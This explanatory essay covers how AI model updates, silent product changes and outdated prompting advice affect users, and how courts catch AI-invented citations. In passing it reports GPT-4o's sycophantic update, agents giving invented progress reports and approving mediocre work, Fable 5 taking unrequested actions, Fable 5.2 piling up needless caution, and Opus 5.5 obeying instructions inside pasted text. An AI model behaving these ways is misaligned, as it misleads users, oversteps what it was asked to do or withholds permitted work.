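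Some of the new errors are hard to anticipate. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey. Qwen3 also got a simple arithmetic problem wrong that Qwen2.5 had solved. In the problem, Judy teaches five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly total of $7,425. Qwen3 gave $2,925, which is the total if only one weekday is counted instead of five.

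To test whether flips are more likely on questions the old model found difficult, Sheng and Lu ranked the questions by how unsure it had been. On a test of general knowledge, a flipped question ranked above an unflipped one 74% to 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On a programming test, the figure was between 44% and 64%. They also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. This produced a clear gain in one of the three examples they describe, where it improved the result by about three tasks out of 164.

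These were small models with any thinking mode switched off, so the rates may not apply to commercial chatbots. Sheng and Lu could read the models' internal numbers and still found no warning sign that worked across tasks and updates. Chatbot users can't see those numbers, so they have even less chance of guessing which answers a model used to get right will be wrong next time. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), release notes rarely list the tasks a new version does worse, so developers have to find out for themselves when their prompts stop working.

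### How people revise their beliefs

After an incompatible update, a user can recover only by noticing new errors and changing her mind about the tool. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how readily people do this. The researchers gave 240 people ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. For each item, people either answered themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI would be right next time. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

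The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its simplest form it treats the starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier answers:

new belief = (S × starting belief + right answers seen) ÷ (S + answers seen)

S measures how firmly a person holds the starting belief. The researchers estimated it by asking people what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 70% with an S of 10 and sees the AI get three of ten grammar questions right should end at (7 + 3) ÷ 20 = 50%. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. This person would therefore end at about 60%, twice the share of questions the AI got right.

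People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate started the next with an estimate about three points higher, even though the tasks had little in common. The study did not test a new model under an old name, but users have more reason to carry over their beliefs in that case than when they switch from grammar to travel planning.

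The average hides a large group who do not seem to revise at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved by close to the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. That comparison makes the people who revised look better than they were, because it leaves out the times they should have revised and did not. Still, "people revise half as much as they should" is a poor description of the data, since most estimates did not change and the rest changed by about the right amount.

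Some people never changed their estimate in all 30 rounds. They had seen results as surprising as those the others saw, but their final estimates were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others. Knowledge of AI did not predict who would keep the same estimate. People were more likely to change their estimate after a surprising result, and they did so slightly more often in the first three rounds of each task than later. Some people who never moved the slider may have changed their opinion too little to bother.

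People's reactions to AI errors may depend less on the kind of error than designers expect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rates participants had seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell much less than its value did. The comparison is rough because success also depended on the participant's own prompt.

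Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on the simplest diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Users may therefore not see it as a special warning when an updated chatbot suddenly fails at something easy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites an earlier study in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse, and a separate study in which notifying people of an update helped to repair their trust after failures.

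None of these experiments reproduces the situation of someone who has used a chatbot for a year. In the belief studies, the AI's accuracy never changed within a task, and the script placed its errors at random, so there was no pattern to learn. Marvin did change, but after only 75 rounds, and its errors followed a simple rule. Participants in both kinds of study found out immediately whether the AI had been right, which chatbot users seldom do. Longer use could make people slower to notice a change, or it could help them spot an odd answer sooner. Ten answers per task are also too few to show much about how any one person thinks. On simulated data, the method that Biswas and colleagues used to label people's patterns of revision identified the right pattern at most 60% of the time.

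### Products that change by themselves

The doctor could have asked the hospital whether it had installed a new version, but a chatbot user often has nobody to ask. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title as a term for changes that materially affect what users see but are not publicly disclosed. Besides replacing the model, a company can change the model's standing instructions, the safety filters, the amount of computing spent on each answer, or the rules that decide which model handles a request.

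They scored nine AI companies on how well they document such changes, and the average was 44% of the available points. All nine give software developers versioned names for their models. Seven also run a chatbot, but none of the seven discloses which exact version its chatbot is using. Even developer names can be misleading. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. One person did the scoring, using public information and ordinary developer access, so the scores measure what outsiders can find out and are weak evidence of how careful the companies are internally.

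**ChatGPT's flattery.** An update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, was completed on 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It published a short explanation the next day and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The results of its tests and of a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

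OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it considered the change subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future. During those few days, people who habitually asked a question again with the opposite slant had some protection, even without knowing that anything had changed. People who had learned from experience to expect ChatGPT to point out a bad plan had no such protection.

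**Routing between models.** In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower one that reasons before answering, and a router, software that picks one of them for each message. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the router chooses based on the difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router broke down for part of the launch period, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

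A router can send the same question one day to a model that shows the reversal curse and the next day to one that hardly does.

**Claude Code.** In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the reports to three separate changes in what Willison (2026) calls the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. The model had not changed, and developers who used it directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline. LeadDev and gu-log (2026) give the dates.

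| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen | Less reasoning before each answer |
| 26 March to 10 April | The program was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it at every turn | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, and users reached their usage limits sooner |
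| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools | Measurably worse code |

Each change affected a different share of users, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so their descriptions of the problem varied widely. Someone working on 1 April might have encountered two of the faults at once, and on 12 April none of the three was active. Users who learned to start a new session whenever Claude became forgetful had a good remedy for the bug, because its effects lasted only until the session ended. The remedy became unnecessary on 10 April, but Anthropic did not publish its explanation until 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

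Anthropic released **Claude Fable 5** in June 2026 with safety filters that sent requests about hacking or dangerous biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Silicon Canals reported that the biology filter also caught routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. Anthropic later said it had accepted such false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

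Another safeguard took effect without notifying users. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered some requests, but Anthropic deliberately limited how useful the answers were. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it only in the model's 319-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Silicon Canals describes the target as work on developing advanced AI, while WinBuzzer (2026) describes it as distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

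The hidden limit affected a tiny share of traffic, but those affected included researchers who test models and publish the results. Anyone who hit it would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and said it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 too. WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and get around, and may lead to more false alarms.

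The filters have since spread to other models. Fable 5's biology requests now go to Opus 5, and according to Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and 5.5, some requests to those models may go to Opus 4.8. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

### Which of these are mode changes?

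Some of these changes switched the product to another mode, as happened to airline crews, and others replaced its behaviour altogether.

| Change | Mode change? | Could the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | No, a new version replaced the old one | Only in the answers |
| GPT-5's router | Yes, software chose the mode for each message | Not clearly at launch |
| Claude Code's default effort | Yes, the default moved from one setting to another | Yes, by looking up the setting |
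| Claude Code's memory bug | Yes, by accident, since it began after a long break | Only in the answers |
| Claude Code's 25-word limit | No, new instructions replaced the old ones | Only in the answers |
| Fable 5's visible fallback | Yes, a filter chose the mode | Yes, from a notice |
| Fable 5's hidden limit | Yes, a filter chose the mode | No |

When a product has changed mode, its old behaviour still exists. A Claude Code user who knew about the effort setting could put it back to high, and someone who sees a fallback notice can avoid blaming Fable 5 for an error by Opus. For these changes, users need only a clear on-screen indicator and the habit of checking it. But nobody could switch back to the earlier GPT-4o until OpenAI restored it, so an indicator would have shown users that something had changed but not what they needed to relearn.

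An indicator also helps less when the user did not cause the change. A user who asks an ordinary question about a long document may get a weaker model because of one paragraph in it. Airbus crews could similarly enter a dangerous mode indirectly by selecting a new altitude, although a chatbot user usually has time to read the notice.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to log any change to a deployed system's standing instructions, filters, routing or computing budget within a fixed period. Such a log would have covered the lower effort setting and the 25-word limit. It would probably have missed the worst part of the memory fault, because Anthropic intended the program to clear old reasoning only once and would have logged it that way. The first evidence of the program's real behaviour came from user complaints.

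## Prompting advice from one model generation to the next, 2022 to 2026

A company can change a chatbot without telling anyone, but users write part of its instructions themselves. Since 2022, courses, online guides and the AI companies' own manuals have taught them phrases meant to improve the answers, such as "think step by step", "act as an expert" and "double-check your answer". Each phrase is based on the assumption that the model has a particular weakness, such as answering too hastily. Researchers can easily test such an assumption by asking a model the same questions with and without the phrase.

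### "Think step by step"

A language model works from what it has already written, so if it has to answer a five-step calculation at once, it has nowhere to keep the results of the first four steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that models did much better at arithmetic and logic when a prompt got them to write out the steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could be enough to prompt this.

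Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the phrase "Think step by step" at the Wharton School on eight models, including three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps unprompted. They asked 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each 25 times per instruction because answers vary. The table shows how much better some of the models did with the phrase than with an instruction to answer directly without explanation.

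| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4% (could be chance) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3% |

The phrase made answers 5 to 15 seconds slower on the ordinary models and 10 to 20 seconds slower on the reasoning models. The larger gains also exaggerate what most users would have noticed, because many of the models wrote out some steps even when the researchers gave no instruction. Users who told the model to skip the explanation stood to lose the most.

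Average accuracy also hides a loss of consistency. Sonnet 3.5 got 10.1% more of the questions right on all 25 tries when it reasoned step by step, but Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.2% fewer. Writing out steps gives a model more chances to make mistakes on easy questions. The measure is very strict, since a model that is right 98% of the time gets all 25 tries right only 60% of the time. Consistency matters much more to a company that runs the same prompt thousands of times a day than to someone who asks a question once.

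Some phrases similar to the old one have since become risky. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model may refuse a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning word for word or in a fixed format. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that such a request can trigger a fallback from that model to the weaker Opus 4.8. A teacher whose saved prompt ends with "write out your full reasoning" could therefore be getting worse answers. The opposite instruction has also become less effective. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide from November 2026, reports that telling the model to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

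### "Act as an expert"

AI companies used to recommend giving the model a role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's advice to "assign a role", an Anthropic template that addresses the model as an expert tax analyst, and an OpenAI example that calls it a world-class Python developer. The idea was that a model learns from text of very uneven quality, and that describing an expert would steer it towards the better text.

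Basil and colleagues tested role prompts on six OpenAI and Google models. They used the 198 science questions from the earlier Wharton study, on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 65%, and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. Again they asked each question 25 times. On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On the other set, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved somewhat with all five expert roles, and the other five models did not. The only significant gain on the science questions came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. A few odd results like this are to be expected with so many combinations of role and model.

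Assigning a model a role could also do harm. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused on average about 11 of the 25 tries at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise.

All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the study cannot show whether the advice became outdated or never worked. Basil and colleagues note that a role can still change an answer's tone. If roles mainly made answers sound more expert, users could easily have believed that the answers were also more often right.

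### Strict rules and a better model

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found that the same instruction can help one model and hold back the next. He gave school mathematics problems to three OpenAI models in three ways: the question alone, the question with a request to think step by step, and the question with strict rules. The rules told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and that it must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, and show every step.

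| Model | Problems | Right with question alone | Right with step by step | Right with strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 1,238 | 1,269 | 1,238 |

In one problem, a host invites 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests do not turn up. The answer is 12 bags. Working step by step, GPT-4o first reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave nine. The strict rules prevented this error by keeping it to what the problem stated. GPT-5 did not need that help, and the rules made it misread ordinary wording. It concluded that a phone "two times older" than a one-year-old phone must be three years old, and in a problem about lemonade it could not settle what "the same price" meant.

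Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion", in which rules that kept earlier models from making mistakes hold back later ones. The GPT-5 result is the stronger half of his case, since the model solved 31 more problems on the full set with the step-by-step prompt than with the strict rules. The strict prompt also asked for step-by-step working but did no better than the bare question, so its other rules must have cancelled the benefit.

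The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weaker. The rules led by four problems out of 100, and Khan asked each question only once. Two of the cases he presents as failures of the step-by-step prompt are doubtful. In one, the model reached the expected answer through odd reasoning. In the other, it continued the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, which Khan marks as wrong because he expects 18. The gaps in that sequence are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next number should be 17.

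Khan's figures also give some reason to keep the old phrase. Asking GPT-5 to think step by step raised its score by 2.4 points, close to the gains that Meincke and colleagues found for o3-mini and o4-mini. They consider gains of that size rarely worth the wait. But GPT-5's errors fell by nearly two-fifths, from 79 to 48, and someone who asks a few important questions a day might be willing to wait another 20 seconds for that.

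### Three pairs of old and new models

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) examines whether prompting techniques generally lose value from one model version to the next. The researchers, at the University of Rostock, gave 195 Python programming tasks to three older models and three newer ones, three times each, and ran tests on the code. With a plain request, each model solved between 68 and 83 tasks on average. The researchers then tried adding two worked examples, an instruction to think step by step, step-by-step instructions with both right and deliberately wrong examples, and an instruction to express all reasoning as code.

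The table shows how many more or fewer tasks each addition solved than the plain request, averaged over the three runs and rounded.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 → GPT-4o | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B → Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | +8 → +2 | −4 → +2 | +7 → +9 |
| Step by step | −1 → −2 | −2 → −1 | +7 → −3 |
| Right and wrong examples | +7 → +8 | −4 → +5 | +4 → +10 |
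| Reasoning as code | −6 → −3 | 0 → −1 | +5 → −3 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the techniques lost value in the GPT pair, gained value in the Qwen pair and had mixed results in the Mistral pair. They suggest that the GPT models had absorbed much of what the techniques used to provide. The counts only partly support this. In the GPT pair, worked examples lost most of their value, but the other three techniques hardly changed or did slightly better on the newer model. Many of the differences are also no larger than the variation between identical runs. Given a plain request, Qwen2.5 solved 69, 74 and 75 tasks in three runs.

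The Mistral pair shows the sharpest reversal, with step-by-step instructions going from a gain on seven tasks to a loss on three. But Mistral-Large has 123 billion parameters and Mistral-7B about seven billion, so this compares a large model with a small one more than a new version with an old one.

The Rostock study repeats part of an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, which also tested GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks. In the earlier study, GPT-4o got about eight more tasks right when given worked examples, the same gain the Rostock study found for GPT-3.5. If the earlier figure is right, worked examples helped GPT-4o as much as GPT-3.5. The Rostock study also found GPT-4o about 6.5 points less accurate overall than the earlier study did. That is about 13 tasks, more than any technique in the table gained or lost, so some difference in the set-up evidently mattered more than the prompts.

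All six models are old by the standards of late 2026. Rudyk and colleagues chose them because the tasks come from public code, and a model trained after the tasks were published in early 2024 might have seen the answers. The same problem affects any attempt to track prompting advice over several generations with one fixed set of questions.

### Harnesses that outlive the weakness

Developers of agents make the same kind of assumption on a larger scale, because they write long-standing instructions and build a harness around the model. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, harnesses contain assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and these become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in at once, so Anthropic's engineers changed the harness to clear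 the conversation and start a fresh agent with a written handover. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early and the resets were "dead weight". Anthropic reports in another engineering post that each reset also made the system more complicated, slower and more expensive to run.

That post also shows how to find out which parts of a harness still matter. An engineer had built a harness with one agent to plan an application, a second to build it and a third to test it. To simplify it, the engineer first removed a lot at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then took out one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed to work in short stages, but without the planner it started work too soon and produced a thinner application. The tester was still useful for jobs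 at the edge of what the model could do alone, but was an unnecessary expense for easier ones. These are one person's judgements about a small number of runs, one of which took about four hours and cost $124.

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 gives a simpler example. Earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots.

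Weaknesses can also come back in a different form. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session or trims its own work, according to its prompting guide. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining context, so Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown. The engineers were right to drop the resets for Opus 4.5, but that did not show that later models could do without them.

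### The 80% cut

In July 2026, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions, or system prompt, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

One of the old rules told the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was sometimes wrong, because complicated code may need a long explanation and some users want one, but it kept the rule because older models' comments were often incorrect. The replacement asks for code that "reads like the surrounding code", including how many comments it has. The old rules also conflicted with other instructions. Anthropic found individual requests in its own staff's session records that told the model both to document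 the code as appropriate and to add no comments.

Shihipar now advises against other old habits, such as repeating important instructions and giving examples of how to use a tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes him as saying that examples constrain the newer models, which are more imaginative than the examples. Anthropic's guide to Opus 5, however, still recommends setting the style of progress reports with examples of what the user wants rather than a list of things to avoid.

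The cut applies only to some models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes an outside attempt to capture the prompts that Claude Code sends. The prompt for Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. The prompt for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, which are smaller and cheaper, was still 2,094 words long, with every rule intact. Anthropic can match the prompt to the model because it controls both. But if a user has trimmed a personal instruction file for Fable 5, a request that falls back to an older model still uses the trimmed file.

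### "Double-check your answer"

The advice to tell a model to check its work assumes that it won't do so unless asked. Anthropic tells users of Opus 5 to delete such instructions. According to its guide, the model already checks its own work, so telling it to "double-check your answer" or add a final verification step makes it check too much and raises the cost without improving the result. The same goes for verification steps built into older harnesses.

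The guide to Fable 5, which was on sale at the same time, gives nearly the opposite advice for long jobs. It recommends telling the model to check its work at regular intervals using separate agents, which tend to do better than a model criticising itself. It also recommends telling the model to compare each claim of progress with evidence from the session, such as test output. In Anthropic's testing, this instruction nearly eliminated invented progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Someone who read only the Opus guide and applied it to all Claude models would delete an instruction that works for Fable 5.

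Neither guide is a reason for people to stop checking. The engineer who built the three-agent harness found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. At first, even the separate tester found real problems and then reasoned its way to approving the work. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. The advice to delete "double-check your answer" is therefore mostly about saving money on a check that the model makes anyway.

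### "Be conservative"

People who use AI to review code often tell it to be conservative or to report only serious problems, to avoid false alarms. Anthropic's Opus 5 guide also warns that such instructions can now hide errors, because the model may take them literally and report less, even though most of its additional findings are real.

An example with invented numbers shows what has changed. An older reviewer reports 50 problems, 10 of them real. Told to be conservative, it reports 15, eight of them real. The user loses two real bugs but avoids 33 false alarms, which is worthwhile. A newer reviewer reports 22 problems, 20 of them real. Told to be conservative, it reports eight, all real, so the user avoids two false alarms but loses 12 real bugs.

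The user is unlikely to notice, because a good reviewer would also produce a short list for good code. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding and filtering the list in a separate step, where the user can at least see what the filter removed.

### New models need new limits

Better models make some old instructions unnecessary, but prompts may not keep getting shorter, because Anthropic's guides also list new behaviour that users may want to restrain. Opus 5 writes longer answers than its predecessors, starts more helper agents, and can add steps that nobody requested. The guide suggests telling it to deliver what the user asked for and to mention a better approach in a sentence without switching to it. Fable 5 occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email, so users who have only described a problem should tell it to report its findings and stop.

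Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says that prompts written for Opus 5 should work well without changes, but it advises users to test the effort setting again because the same level name does not stand for the same amount of thinking in the two models. Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or exceeds Opus 5 at high effort on coding and office work. Opus 5.5 also has a new tendency to sometimes follow instructions inside pasted text, so a person who pastes an email and asks for a summary may need to mark where the email begins and ends.

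Old instructions can also work badly with a new model's behaviour. Some earlier models gave so many progress updates that developers told them to hold all findings for the final response. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells developers who want more updates to remove such instructions before adding new ones.

The November 2026 guide to Fable 5.2 advises anyone carrying over a system prompt or harness from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 to review the instructions written for those models, which were only a few months old. A section headed "Keep caution from piling up" addresses agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. Limits that a user added to restrain Fable 5 could well contribute to this excess caution. Fable 5.2 also sometimes stops before finishing a long task, especially at low or medium effort, so Anthropic supplies a new instruction telling it to be persistent.

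Developers should make these changes in new conversations only, because Fable 5.2 may return an error if a stored conversation resumes with altered instructions.

Anthropic has also added to the published prompts for its chat apps. Willison compared the versions for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a new passage forbidding the model to reproduce song lyrics. After Claude 4 was released, Willison had observed that a system prompt often amounts to a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. Breunig (2026) makes the same kind of comparison in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and concludes that prompt writers have to work with models and products that keep changing.

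### What "no measurable loss" can miss

Most of the evidence for deleting instructions comes from one company, which has an interest in presenting its new models as needing less help. The claim about Claude Code's prompt also rests on coding evaluations, which mainly measure correctness and cost. Shihipar explains that Anthropic made Claude Code's early rules so strict to avoid the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. Coding evaluations are poorly suited to detecting such accidents.

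Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule against deleting files reduces accidental deletions from one in 1,000 sessions to one in 10,000. If Anthropic removed the rule and ran 1,000 test tasks, there would be a 37% chance of no accidents, so the test could easily miss the difference. With a million customer sessions a day, removing the rule would increase accidents from about 100 a day to about 1,000. The deleted rules that Shihipar describes in detail, however, concern comments and planning documents, where mistakes do little harm, and he still considers tight instructions appropriate in "highly important areas".

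Little independent evidence exists, but it supports a similar conclusion. If Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had deleted all his old fixes because models have improved, the problem of forgotten file counts would have returned.

### Instructions that state what the user wants

Product Compass advises people to keep their constraints, put a date on their calibrations and delete their scaffolding. Constraints include approval requirements and anything else the user considers non-negotiable, while scaffolding means instructions that make up for something the model does badly. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether an instruction would still be needed if the model never made a mistake.

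| Instruction | Needed with a perfect model? | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | No | Test without it |
| "Double-check your answer" | No | Test without it, for each model separately |
| "Report only serious bugs" | Only if the user really does not want the others | Ask for everything once and compare |
| "Do not email clients without asking me" | Yes | Keep it |
| "Never put patients' names in a file" | Yes | Keep it |

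A better model does not make the last two rules obsolete, because they depend on what the user is willing to allow. Fable 5's unrequested emails are a reason to state such rules more clearly than before. Newer models follow instructions more closely, which also helps here, although it causes problems when a user has exaggerated a rule to make an older model follow it. Whether to give an agent email access at all is a separate decision, and a limit on access does not depend on the model following instructions.

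An instruction's wording often doesn't show whether it works around a model's flaws or serves another purpose. "Write no comments" made up for bad comments in Claude Code, but it could equally be a team's house style. Khan's rule against outside common sense looks like a prohibition, but it was a fix for GPT-4o's mistakes. The person who wrote an instruction usually knows its purpose but may have left by the time a new model arrives.

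Writing the reason next to each rule solves most of this problem, because it shows which rules to retest when a new model is released. A rule like "write no comments, because the old model got them wrong" needs a new test, unlike "write no comments, because our clients see this code." Including the reason may also help the model, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5 tends to do better when the prompt explains the purpose of a request.

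## Checking AI answers as the errors become harder to see, 2023 to 2026

Even a well-worded prompt produces some wrong answers that people have to catch. Court filings are a good record of how well they do this, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for errors, the cited decisions are on file, and judges publish what went wrong.

### What goes wrong in court filings

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the other side and the judge questioned them, the lawyers handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The reference given for *Varghese* leads to a different case, so a rule to confirm that every cited case exists would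 have stopped the filing.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors. It lists ten invented items, one false quotation and seven misdescribed decisions in the Avianca filing. Subtler errors were therefore present from the start, but readers could see that the filing was worthless without finding them.

In February 2026, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote for a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that AI errors in legal filings now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 invented quotations, 15 of them attributed to court decisions, and five other serious misstatements. For example, it cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when that decision had upheld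 the penalty. A lawyer who checked only that *Lewis* existed would have missed the error, because the case was real and the reference was correct.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, sorts the errors in real court filings into five kinds and tests whether AI can catch them. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and added 300 AI-written case summaries that they had checked by hand. The table shows what exposes each kind of error and how often GPT-5 caught it when it could search legal databases and the web.

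| Error | Check that exposes it | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the reference in a legal database | Nearly all |
| The reference belongs to a different case | Look it up and compare the names | Nearly all |
| The page number is wrong | Open the decision at that page | 52.8% |
| The quotation is false | Search the decision for the quoted words | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | Read the decision | 83.2% |

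Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official ones, so the model had nothing to compare.

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. It caught 84.4% of the planted errors overall, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were counted as wrong. A few of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the original human authors, such as a citation to volume 216 of a law report that should have been to volume 276. A lawyer would still have to open the decisions, but could use such a checker to choose which to open first.

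Some false descriptions of a source can't be checked against a single passage. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests models on false claims, including one that a court declined to consider a common defence that its decision never mentions. A person has to read the whole decision to refute that claim.

Even a simple lookup has failed to expose a fake case. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian recalls that two legal databases once carried the text of a fake case because it appeared inside a real court opinion. The databases later added disclaimers and turned the fake case into an image.

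### Has the mix of errors shifted?

Published court decisions show little sign of the shift that Elrod's observation suggests, from invented cases to misused real ones. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton analysed 342 American entries in Charlotin's database from June 2023 to October 2025 and found invented cases or citations in 91%. Charlotin's worldwide list for 22 April to 6 May 2026 specifies the type of error in 48 entries, of which 42 (88%) involve invented material. The counts for 19 to 29 May are the same.

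About half of these filings contain more than one kind of error. Across the two periods in 2026, 57 of the 96 decisions mention a false quotation or a misdescribed source, usually alongside something invented. Twelve of the 57 mention nothing invented, so checking that each cited case exists would have found nothing wrong. Seven of those 12 are among the 36 decisions about lawyers, and five are among the 56 about people representing themselves. This is consistent with lawyers having learned to look cases up, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

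Published decisions also include only errors that somebody noticed. UNC Law Library observes that courts tend to recognise the plainer types, a fake case or a fake quotation from a real one. If filings increasingly misdescribed real cases, many of those errors would never reach Charlotin's list. The list can therefore show that invented cases remain common, but not how common the subtler errors have become.

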